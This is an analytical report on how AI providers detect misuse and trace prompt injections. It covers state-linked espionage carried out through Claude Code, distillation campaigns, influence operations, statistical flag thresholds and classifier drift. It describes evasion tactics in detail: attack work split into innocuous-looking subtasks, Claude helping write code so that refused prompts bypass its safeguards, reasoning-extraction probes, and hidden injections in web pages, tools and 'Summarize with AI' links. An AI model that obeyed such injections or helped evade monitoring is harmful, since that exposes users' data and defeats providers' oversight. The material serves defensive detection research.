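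Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other affected AI labs. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. Meanwhile, its customers still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention.

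The developers then wrote a test that sent the platform prompts that Claude normally rejects. The test failed if any of these prompts reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers presented as a fix for excessive refusals. If the rerouting works, the platform's customers will trigger fewer flags at Anthropic without changing what they ask for. A provider that judged whether its bans worked by counting later flags could mistake this for a fall in misuse.

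The chikungunya research also continued. Claude helped edit the results, which now emphasized what the modified virus had lost instead of what it had gained. Anthropic says it is using its findings to develop new detection measures, but it doesn't name a new classifier for this case. It has launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development, where it also investigated several operations.

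### An espionage campaign made of routine tasks

The operation described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) was much harder to recognize from a single request than the grant application, which described the worrying research in one place. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

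The group built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person chose a target, and the program divided the attack into technical jobs such as scanning a network or testing a password. It gave these jobs to separate instances of Claude and left out the wider context, so each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defenses. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

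Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. This fits the experiments by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, in which related tasks were easier to recognize together than separately, but Anthropic doesn't say what it measured. At its peak, the operation carried out several actions per second, and it gave Claude much more text than it got back because Claude was analyzing stolen data. Anthropic cites both as evidence that Claude was working autonomously, not as the signals that exposed the group. Neither would be enough for a ban, since ordinary coding agents also work fast and read large files.

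Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organizations and authorities, improved its cyber classifiers, and began developing early-warning systems for autonomous attacks. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation started, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

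### Campaigns to copy a model

Distillation campaigns should leave more traces because they need many answers to train a model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. But the accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily match.

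Anthropic's evidence included several of the signals that social media platforms use to link accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic presents most of this as evidence of who was responsible, so it may have first detected the campaigns from something else, such as the large number of repetitive prompts.

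In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) describes the 16 million exchanges as ones Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". This cautious wording is reasonable because at least one of the proxy networks, which resell access to models, mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers.

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The attackers told the model to keep its reasoning in the user's main language, trying to make it reveal reasoning that Google normally summarizes. Google says its systems recognized the attack "in real time" and protected the reasoning, but doesn't say what signal they used or how many accounts were involved.

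In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that the companies also used multiple cloud providers and intermediaries that scramble user metadata. These methods could hide the kind of evidence that led Anthropic to DeepSeek's researchers.

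Anthropic named seven labs in its own September report, five of which are also in the advisory. The campaign by Alibaba was the largest it had ever measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. For three of the labs, the published figures are detailed enough to estimate how busy each account was:

| Campaign | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
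| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days of relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A limit on volume might catch Alibaba's accounts, but probably not the typical account used by Xiaomi or Moonshot. Moonshot's accounts averaged barely more than Khilar's planted accounts, which sent about five prompts a day, although averages can hide a few very busy accounts.

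Labs may be easier to notice while they are testing ways to get past the safeguards. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. A provider that compares rejected requests could detect the tests before the main campaign begins.

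### When the account holder isn't the attacker

Moonshot's relayed traffic was also hard to recognize because real customers had written it. Anthropic found that Moonshot was forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as output from its own Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected requests from customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code.

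These requests come from ordinary use, so they are just as varied. Comparing topics, as Khilar's monitor does, would probably work as badly here as it did for campaigns with a broad mixture of instructions.

Classifier scores can also be misleading. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The customer thought Kimi was doing the analysis, but the request came to Anthropic through one of the fraudulent accounts that Moonshot used. If a classifier had flagged the request, the flag would have been on that account, not the customer's. It would have been good evidence of harmful use but would have shown little about the distillation.

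Stolen credentials create a similar problem. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and related organizations for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. The hacktivist rotated the keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. A method that adds up evidence over an account's whole history could count the owner's harmless sessions in the attacker's favor. The provider can stop the attack by disabling the stolen key, without punishing the victim by banning the account.

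Resellers also mix customers together. Anthropic found one account relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer spent about an hour using it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The proxy networks behind Alibaba's campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Two accounts in the same network may therefore belong to different campaigns, or to people who only want access to Claude.

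### Evidence from outside the service

Influence operations often look coordinated on social media but not to the AI provider. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to write for about 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 fake commenters on X helped promote them. The Malaysian election platform used one Claude account to manage about a thousand fake X accounts. Linking Claude accounts wouldn't have helped in either case, because each operation used only one.

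An AI company may see an operation before it reaches the public, which Anthropic considers an advantage, but drafts can look like ordinary journalism. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce daily material for a radio station, and most of it appeared to come from a local journalist. Anthropic found the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The project also confirmed the identities of the people involved.

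Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. The operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 political tweets that would look like spontaneous public opinion. The same template was also used to advertise shops, so a detector that searched for it would have found those ads too.

In another operation, the participants shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination. Anthropic linked them to an Iranian opposition group because their work followed the same instructions on a shared AI agent platform. At least four of them worked for the group's official media outlets.

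Google Threat Intelligence Group describes HONESTCUE, malware that asks Gemini for computer code and uses it to download and run more malware. Google's researchers studied samples and concluded that its built-in prompt was unlikely to seem malicious to someone who didn't know it came from malware. The May 2026 edition of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* also draws on investigations of break-ins by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. These investigations can supply evidence that Gemini's own records lack.

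Influence operations can also extend beyond the AI service. Anthropic linked one account, with high confidence, to government officials in the United Arab Emirates. Its user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, created a front organization that copied a real Swiss group's identity, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic couldn't confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience. Another operation, run from a seminary in Mashhad, Iran, paid to promote its content across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

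### What 832 banned accounts can show

A larger sample could help identify signals that recur across attacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attack techniques, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100.

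The score adds the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. It uses safety classifier results along with other intelligence. The researchers add these parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one was missing. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would then appear to pose no risk.

Counting techniques was a poor way to rank accounts, since the count had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score. The espionage group scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had Claude connect the steps of an attack and carry them out.

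The best single marker of risk was lateral movement, which means using access to one computer to reach others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this difference may come from the scoring system itself, because lateral movement is among the activities it weights most heavily.

Anthropic used the findings to update its classifiers and expand its probes. However, the sample contains only banned accounts, so the study can't show how many authorized security testers, who also practice lateral movement, a detector would wrongly flag.

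The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably leaves out many that Anthropic stopped after a few requests. Automated safeguards found some of the accounts and investigators found others, but the study gives no breakdown.

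### Sharing indicators between companies

OpenAI's tip about Kenya gave Anthropic a lead that its own systems may not have provided. Companies also exchange indicators, which are searchable details such as web domains, network addresses and account names. Anthropic published an identifier that connected the network of 70 fake news sites to one operator. It also told Apple and Google how a network of deceptive dating apps avoided detection during app store reviews.

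Attackers can replace many of these details. The chikungunya platform's operator returned within days under new identities, and a Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Habits can last longer. An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts but kept using a program that requested 15 headlines, three fake news stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic built detections around the operation's behavior, although the operator could change the batch size in seconds if they learned that it mattered.

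Governments can add information from their own investigations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Trump administration planned to tell US AI companies about distillation campaigns and the tactics behind them. A Lawfare commentary found the administration's commitments underwhelming.

### Selected successes and missing figures

Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse." They show that detection sometimes works, but not how often, because a report can't include campaigns that nobody noticed.

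Anthropic discloses some failures. In one surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again, and in another it helped across many sessions without intervention. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who had more success after dividing the work into smaller sessions. Two researchers working on toxins and venoms met little resistance because Anthropic had designed its biology classifier mainly to keep novices from building known weapons.

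The reports rarely give how long detection took, though their dates sometimes allow a minimum estimate. The French agency's sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other on September 11, 2025. Anthropic disrupted the operation no earlier than December, at least eleven weeks later. Anthropic calls this early because the sites hadn't yet built a real audience. In another case, a former editor at a Russian state outlet used Claude in a campaign that spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of September 28, 2025. Anthropic intervened at least two months after the vote.

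The reports also mostly omit figures on false positives. The closest figure comes from a search of 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", which found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so an institutional link alone would have been a poor reason for a ban. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 were worrying.

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers continuously test its safeguards and try to evade detection. The lab that tried 12,000 ways to extract Claude's reasoning would have benefited from knowing which signals to avoid. In the biology cases, Anthropic withholds the names of institutions and countries because the scientists may not have intended harm and identifying them could put them at risk.

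But a company could publish figures about its results without revealing its detection rules:

- How many operations each type of signal exposed, with the typical time from first activity to first flag and from first flag to ban.
- How many accounts investigators reviewed and how many turned out to be harmless.
- What share of realistic test campaigns the system caught, at what false positive rate and with how much harmless traffic.
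- How often the company's own systems had already flagged a campaign when an outsider reported it.

Outside reports are especially useful for estimating recall because they don't depend on the company's own detectors. If outsiders report 20 campaigns in a year and the company had already flagged 12 of them, its estimated recall for that kind of campaign would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. But outsiders mostly notice operations that reach the public, so the estimate wouldn't apply to someone privately asking for help with a weapon.

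## Tracing prompt injections to their source

When someone misuses a model, a flag points to the account responsible, but when the flag is for a prompt injection, it usually points to a victim. In an example from OpenAI, an attacker emails misleading text to a user, and the user's AI agent reads it and is tricked into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of the source and never has to interact with the agent, so may not have an account with the provider. Banning the flagged account would punish the user and leave the injection in the source.

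Victims of the same prompt injection share something their agents read, but they may have no payment card, device or topic in common, so linking accounts doesn't help much. To find the shared source, a provider can record where each piece of text came from, group flags by source, and inspect the sources with more flags than expected.

### Recording where text came from

In a typical agent program, the result of each tool call goes straight into the conversation with nothing to mark its origin. Loop & Retry's *Quarantine the tool result* (2026), a developer's blog post, recommends wrapping each result in a record with four fields: the tool, the source (such as a page address or file path), a trust level, and the text itself. The post is about protecting a single agent, but a provider that stored similar records with its scores could compare sessions. Here is an invented example:

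| Read at | Kind of text | Source | Trust level | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Request | The user | User | 7c1e |
| 09:14:10 | Web page | Shop A, returns page | Untrusted | e09b |
| 09:14:15 | Email | Sender B | Untrusted | 41fd |
| 09:14:40 | File | Shared folder C | Untrusted | 93a6 |

Suppose an agent reads a web page and an email, and at 09:14:31 a classifier flags it for trying to forward a bank statement. The injection could be in either the web page or the email, but not in a file the agent opened after the flag. The provider can record a fingerprint of each text, which is a short code calculated from the text. Identical texts produce the same code, so the provider can recognize a text in two sessions without keeping a copy of it.

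The record has to cover many kinds of material. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and web pages as possible sources. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an injection may work without any direct input from the user, so there may be no user request to record. This matters more for always-on agents such as the "dots" in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which work across a user's connected apps.

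Tools can change after a user approves them. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a tool that researchers at Invariant Labs built as a demonstration. It offered a random fact of the day, then later changed its own description to include instructions that made the agent send the user's WhatsApp messages to an attacker's phone number. Both versions would appear as the same source in a log that recorded only the tool's name, but a fingerprint of the description would distinguish them.

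A record can also list the user as the source of text that someone else wrote. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This text arrives in the user's message box, so the provider needs to mark messages that came from a link.

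If the assistant saves the instruction to its memory, it may recommend the company weeks later, in a session where it reads nothing suspicious. The provider can trace that recommendation only if each saved memory has its own record of where it came from.

### Choosing how to group the flags

A provider could group flags by page, domain, text fingerprint, tool or sender, and the right choice depends on how the attacker spread the injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found one template, which told the model to write a story, on 1,463 pages but only two hosts (a host is roughly one website). Another template, which told the model to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. Grouping by host would put flags from the story template into two groups, but would split flags from the other template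 into more than a thousand.

Exact text fingerprints also fail to match reworded copies of an injection, because changing one word changes the fingerprint. Khodayari and colleagues removed punctuation and capital letters, replaced numbers with placeholders, and grouped prompts that shared most of their important words. This reduced 15,387 injections to 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of cases. A provider would have to apply this method to the suspicious passage alone, since the rest of each page would differ.

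The number of flags also depends on what the classifier checks. A classifier that looks for injections in incoming text may flag every session that reads a page containing one. A classifier that checks the agent's actions will flag only the sessions in which the agent followed the injection or began to. Keeping the two kinds of flags separate makes it easier to tell injections that work from those that agents ignore.

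### How many flags are too many

Suppose a page appears in 400 sessions, and 0.2% of all sessions are flagged by chance. The provider would expect 400 × 0.002 = 0.8 flags among those sessions but finds six.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when many sessions each have a small, independent chance of a flag. For six or more, it is:

P(6 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.8) × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8²/2! + 0.8³/3! + 0.8⁴/4! + 0.8⁵/5!) ≈ 0.00018

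Six flags would be strong evidence if the provider already suspected the page. But if the provider checks a million pages like this one, about 180 harmless pages will reach six flags by chance. This is the multiple testing problem, which resembles the effect of base rates on single flags.

One solution is to set the threshold so high that even one false alarm is unlikely. With a threshold of ten flags, the chance that at least one of a million harmless pages reaches it is about 1.4%. With eleven, the chance is about 0.1%, so eleven is the lowest threshold that keeps it under 1%.

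However, this threshold misses real injections that produce six to ten flags. A provider with time to inspect a few dozen pages could instead control the false discovery rate, the average share of harmless pages among those it selects. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks pages by how unlikely their counts are. It then selects the top k pages, where k is the largest number for which:

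p_k ≤ q × k ÷ m

Here p_k is the probability that a harmless page would have at least as many flags as the page ranked k, q is the accepted share of false discoveries, and m is the number of pages tested. The table shows how this works for a million pages, with invented numbers in the third column:

| Flags | Harmless pages expected by luck | Pages found | Estimated share due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
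| 6 or more | 184 | 400 | 46% |
| 7 or more | 21 | 150 | 14% |
| 8 or more | 2 | 60 | 3% |
| 11 or more | 0.001 | 20 | Close to 0% |

If the provider accepts 10% false discoveries, it inspects the 60 pages with eight or more flags and expects about two of them to have that many by chance. With a threshold of eleven flags, it would inspect only 20 pages and miss most of the others.

Both methods depend on the expected number being right. If the page is a guide to network security, its readers may do work that classifiers wrongly flag 2% of the time. The expected number is then 8, and 11 or more flags would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The provider should compare each page with others that people read for similar tasks. It should also count each account only once per source. Otherwise, a developer whose automated test opens the same page 50 times could make that page look dangerous.

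### Injections that rarely work

An injection that models usually ignore is harder to trace from the models' actions. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarize those pages, presenting each page in four formats. Closed-source models followed the injection in 5 of 800 trials, or 0.6%.

If an injection on the page in the example worked that often, it would add only 2.4 flags to the expected 0.8, even if the classifier caught every success. The total would usually fall well short of eleven. With 4,000 sessions, the page would average 32 flags, compared with 8 expected by chance, and 29 would be enough to stand out among a million pages with that many sessions. A large provider is more likely to have that much data, but thousands of users would have to read the page first.

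The format of the page also affects how often injections work. Across all 13 models, they worked in 3.9% of trials when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, but in 1.1% when they kept the HTML, which can reveal that a passage is hidden from human readers. Part of this difference may be because models failed to process the longer HTML versions, since about 20% of those trials ended in an error. A provider should record which format the agent received, because the same page may be more dangerous to one agent than to another.

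### Inspecting the suspected source

An unusually high count shows only that the page and the flags occur together. An investigator still has to find an instruction in the page and check whether it caused the agent's behavior.

Looking at the page in a browser is rarely enough to find the injection. About half the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection were in HTTP headers, technical information that a website sends with a page but browsers don't display. Others were in code comments or in text the same color as the background.

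To test whether a suspicious passage was the cause, the provider could replay the flagged session without it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar technique that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, uses to attack models. Gray Swan collected 85 real agent runs and replayed each one from the point where an attacker could insert text. Replaying a run on a different model can produce unexpected behavior, so an investigator should use the model version from the original session. Agents don't behave identically each time, so the investigator should also replay the session several times with the passage and several times without it.

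If the passage is the cause, the provider can block it and check every other session that read it. In the example, that includes the 394 unflagged sessions, since the classifier may have missed some of the harm. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, quotes OpenAI's security chief as saying the company has prioritized systems for quickly identifying and blocking attack campaigns. This approach doesn't protect the first users an attack reaches, but Willison considers it an advantage of a central service that can monitor all its users, because a new attack should work only for a short time.

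### How common injections are

Several groups have looked for injections on the web and in other traffic. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, for popular injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used its own monitoring data. Forcepoint found the cases in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* by matching phrases such as "If you are an LLM" on public sites. SmarterArticles reports figures from the security company Check Point.

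| Study | Material searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, October 2025 | 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages |
| Google | Several Common Crawl archives, each with 2–3 billion pages | 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 |
| Unit 42 | The company's monitoring data | 12 detailed cases; 14.2% of injections aimed to destroy data |
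| Microsoft | AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days | 50 different prompts from 31 companies |
| Forcepoint | Public websites | 10 confirmed cases |
| Check Point, reported by SmarterArticles | Prompts the company observed | Detections rose about fivefold from March to May 2026, to nearly 1% of prompts |

Khodayari and colleagues' results work out to injections in about 8 of every million pages, while Check Point flagged nearly 10,000 of every million prompts. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because many of the prompts Check Point counted could contain the same injection. Some of its detections may also be false alarms, and a change to its detector could account for some of the increase in detections.

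The web figure is probably too low, because the researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases and could have missed new, disguised or non-English injections. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple commands to override instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections directly told the model to abandon its task, but their search was designed to find that kind of wording.

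Most of the injections they found don't look like attempts to steal from users. Website operators placed about 81% of the ones found in Common Crawl, often to interfere with automated data collection. In the full collection, which includes results from two other search services, the most common template was a request for random numbers. More than 4,000 injections were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, while 13 were meant to extract secrets or a model's hidden instructions. Google also found mostly pranks, promotion and attempts to deter AI agents, with few sophisticated attacks.

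Injections can stay online for a long time. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. A provider can therefore gather evidence about many web injections over months, but the same page may also affect thousands of its sessions before someone removes the text.

Microsoft counted prompts, so its figures don't measure how many people clicked the links or how often an assistant saved the instruction. It traced the trend to publicly available software, including CiteMET, a package that supplies ready-made code for the buttons. Looking for a common tool behind different sources is useful because a filter for the shared pattern could catch many companies' buttons, while blocking one company's website would leave the others' working.

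### Incidents with legitimate and criminal sources

Unit 42 describes a scam page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 injection attempts. The hidden text instructed AI systems that review advertisements to approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack worked against a real ad reviewer. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports a similar gap between concern and confirmed harm. OWASP, an organization that publishes software security guidance, still ranks prompt injection first among risks to applications that use language models.

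The source can also be a well-known company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts asking for data from users' machines and for the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse, and the company said it would stop sending them. A detector that trusted large, established domains could have missed these prompts. But blocking the whole domain would have cut off Alibaba's cloud customers, so blocking the specific text would have been a better response.

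### Where tracing breaks down

Articles about prompt injection can produce some of the strongest false alarms. When Google searched for known injection phrases, most matches were harmless material such as research papers and security articles. Unit 42's article quotes many attacks and opens with a notice telling AI agents to treat the content as educational and not follow the commands. A classifier that scans incoming text could flag the quotations, the notice, or both in almost every session where an agent reads the article.

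Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because the number of flags really is far above chance. Comparing flags on a page's text with flags on agents' actions can help. If a page triggers many text flags but no extra action flags, it may be an article about injections, or it may be a real injection that current models resist, so someone still has to read it. Google checked whether the suspicious text was part of the document's overall narrative or seemed out of place.

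Targeted injections cause the opposite problem because they leave too little evidence. If an attacker writes a different email to each victim, each email appears in only one session, and a harmless session has a 0.2% chance of being flagged. Among a million harmless emails that each appear once, about 2,000 would be flagged. If the attacker instead sends the same email to 20 employees and their agents all read it, five flags would be enough to make it stand out among a million harmless emails that each appear in 20 sessions. Grouping by sender might connect emails with different text, but only if the attacker reuses an address.

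A website can also show different text to different visitors, so an investigator who opens a page later may find nothing wrong. Khodayari and colleagues note that an operator could send an injection only to AI agents, so an ordinary web crawler would never receive it. Unit 42 found code that assembled the hidden instruction in the browser after a delay, so a scan of the original page would miss it.

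Comparing the fingerprint from the flagged session with a new one could reveal the difference, but ordinary pages also change, for example when they show new ads. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked injections they had found in visible or hidden page elements. About 34% were gone, and they note that this could reflect either ordinary changes or different treatment of automated browsers. Saving the suspicious passage when the session is flagged would avoid this problem, where privacy rules allow it.

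Finally, the provider may have no record of the source. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* says that when ChatGPT retrieves data from a business customer's connected apps, it doesn't keep that data in long-term storage. The retention settings of the customer's workspace determine how long the retrieved text is kept. Once that text is deleted, a provider that kept no fingerprint or source name can still count the flagged sessions but can't group them by source.

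The customer may still have the missing information. Microsoft published searches that companies can run on their own email, chat and click records to find links containing suspicious prompts. These searches can identify which employees received or clicked a link even if the AI provider has deleted the conversation. But one company's records may contain only one or two cases, and rules on comparing customers' data may prevent the provider from connecting them with cases elsewhere.

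## Telling a change in the model from a change in its users

The methods so far detect an account, group or page that stands out from the rest of the traffic. Sometimes the flag rate rises across the whole service and none of them stands out. Suppose a provider flags 0.30% of sessions in one month and 0.36% in the next. More users may be asking for harmful things. The provider may also have updated the model or the classifier, or launched a product whose users do harmless work that the classifier often flags.

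### From the flag rate to the rate of harm

The flag rate combines correct flags and false ones:

r = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Here r is the flag rate, π is the true share of harmful sessions, TPR (the true positive rate) is recall, and FPR is the false positive rate. Solving for π gives:

π = (r − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

| Situation | Flag rate | Recall | False positive rate | Estimated share of harmful sessions |
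|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.30% | 80% | 0.20% | 0.125% |
| Second month, classifier works as before | 0.36% | 80% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Second month, more false flags | 0.36% | 80% | 0.26% | 0.125% |
| Second month, steady flag rate but lower recall | 0.30% | 50% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

The 20% rise in flags means that harm has risen 60% if the classifier works as before, but that harm hasn't risen if the false positive rate has moved to 0.26%. The two explanations differ by only six false flags in every 10,000 harmless sessions, which a provider could easily overlook. The estimate of harm is this sensitive because two-thirds of the flags in the first month were already false. Harm can also rise 60% while the flag rate stays steady, if recall falls.

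A model update affects the formula differently depending on what the classifier reads. If it reads only prompts, the update changes the flag rate only when users start asking for different things. If it reads replies, a model that refuses less often produces more harmful replies to the same requests, so π rises even if the users haven't changed. If the classifier is a probe, the provider usually has to train a new one for each model, so recall and the false positive rate may change on the same day as the model.

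### Controls that separate the causes

The table shows what a provider would typically find if only one thing had changed and the flag rate had gone up.

| Cause | Fixed prompts, replayed | Old classifier on current traffic | Flag rate at the old mix of users | Hand-labeled flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More misuse | No change | Rises too | Still up | More are harmful |
| Model refuses less | More flags | Rises too | Still up | More are harmful |
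| New classifier makes more mistakes | More flags, from the new classifier only | No change | Still up | Fewer are harmful |
| New product with harmless users | No change | Rises too | Back to normal | Fewer are harmful |
| Classifier is out of date | No change | No help | Often still up | Fewer are harmful |

To replay fixed prompts, the provider has the old and new models answer the same stored set and scores all the replies with both classifiers. These are invented results for 50,000 prompts:

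| | Flags from old classifier | Flags from new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 150 | 178 |
| New model | 152 | 181 |

The new classifier accounts for nearly all of the increase. This test is most useful when a provider changes both at once, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Fable 5 with a wider safety margin. As when testing a suspected injection, the provider should run each replay more than once. The test covers only the behavior included in the prompts.

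Running the old classifier in parallel serves the same purpose on real traffic. The old classifier scores a random sample of sessions without acting on them, and the provider compares its flag rate with the new classifier's. This takes more compute with probes, because the provider has to run the old model on the same text to get the activations the old probe needs.

A change in the mix of users can raise the flag rate even if every group behaves as before:

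| Group | Flag rate, both months | Share of sessions, first month | Share of sessions, second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat users | 0.20% | 90% | 84% |
| Coding agents | 1.20% | 10% | 16% |
| Whole service | – | 0.30% flagged | 0.36% flagged |

Reweighting applies each group's current flag rate to the old shares, which gives 0.30% again. The groups could be products, countries, customer types, or topics taken from aggregate summaries of usage. Users of a new product have no old share, so the provider has to report them separately.

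Hand-labeling is the only one of these controls that measures harm directly. Labeling a random sample of all sessions is inefficient, because 10,000 sessions would include only about 12 harmful ones in the first month and 20 in the second if harm had risen 60%, and chance alone could produce much of that difference. A random sample of flags shows a clearer difference. Of 300 flags from the second month, about 134 (45%) should be correct if harm has risen, compared with about 84 (28%) if false flags have risen.

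Reviewers who label only flagged sessions can't find the harmful ones the classifier missed. In the first month, about 1 unflagged session in 4,000 was harmful, so they would have to read thousands to find one. The provider can sample more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used a similar check in a study of AI agents that cheat on programming tasks. Language models reviewed every submission that a detector had flagged as cheating and a random 10% of the rest, with the experimental condition hidden. In the first experiment, 78% of the flags were correct. Vaid then revised the detector, and at least 99.4% were correct in the next six experiments. Comparing raw flag counts before and after that revision would have made the agents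 look more honest than they were.

### An alarm for small, lasting changes

The cumulative sum that tracked the turns of a conversation earlier can also track daily flag counts. Suppose a provider normally gets 300 flags a day from 100,000 sessions and wants to notice a lasting increase of about 30. It subtracts the normal count plus half of that increase:

new total = max(0, old total + today's flags − 315)

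The alarm goes off when the total passes 70.

| Day | Flags | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 308 | 0 |
| 2 | 291 | 0 |
| 3 | 322 | 7 |
| 4 | 331 | 23 |
| 5 | 318 | 26 |
| 6 | 340 | 51 |
| 7 | 327 | 63 |
| 8 | 334 | 82 (alarm) |

If flags occur independently, the daily count varies by about 17 in either direction. A rule that triggers only when one day's count is three times that far above normal would need 352 flags and would have missed this increase. The cumulative sum detects it in six days because it adds up the small daily excesses. Real counts also vary with weekdays, holidays and product launches, so the provider should choose the limit by testing it on past weeks.

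Flag counts don't show score changes that stay below the threshold. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) therefore tested an alarm that uses the whole distribution of scores. For every possible score, it compares the share of recent items at or below that score with the share in a fixed reference sample, and takes the largest gap. If 90% of the reference scores but 70% of recent ones are below 0.1, the largest gap is at least 20 percentage points.

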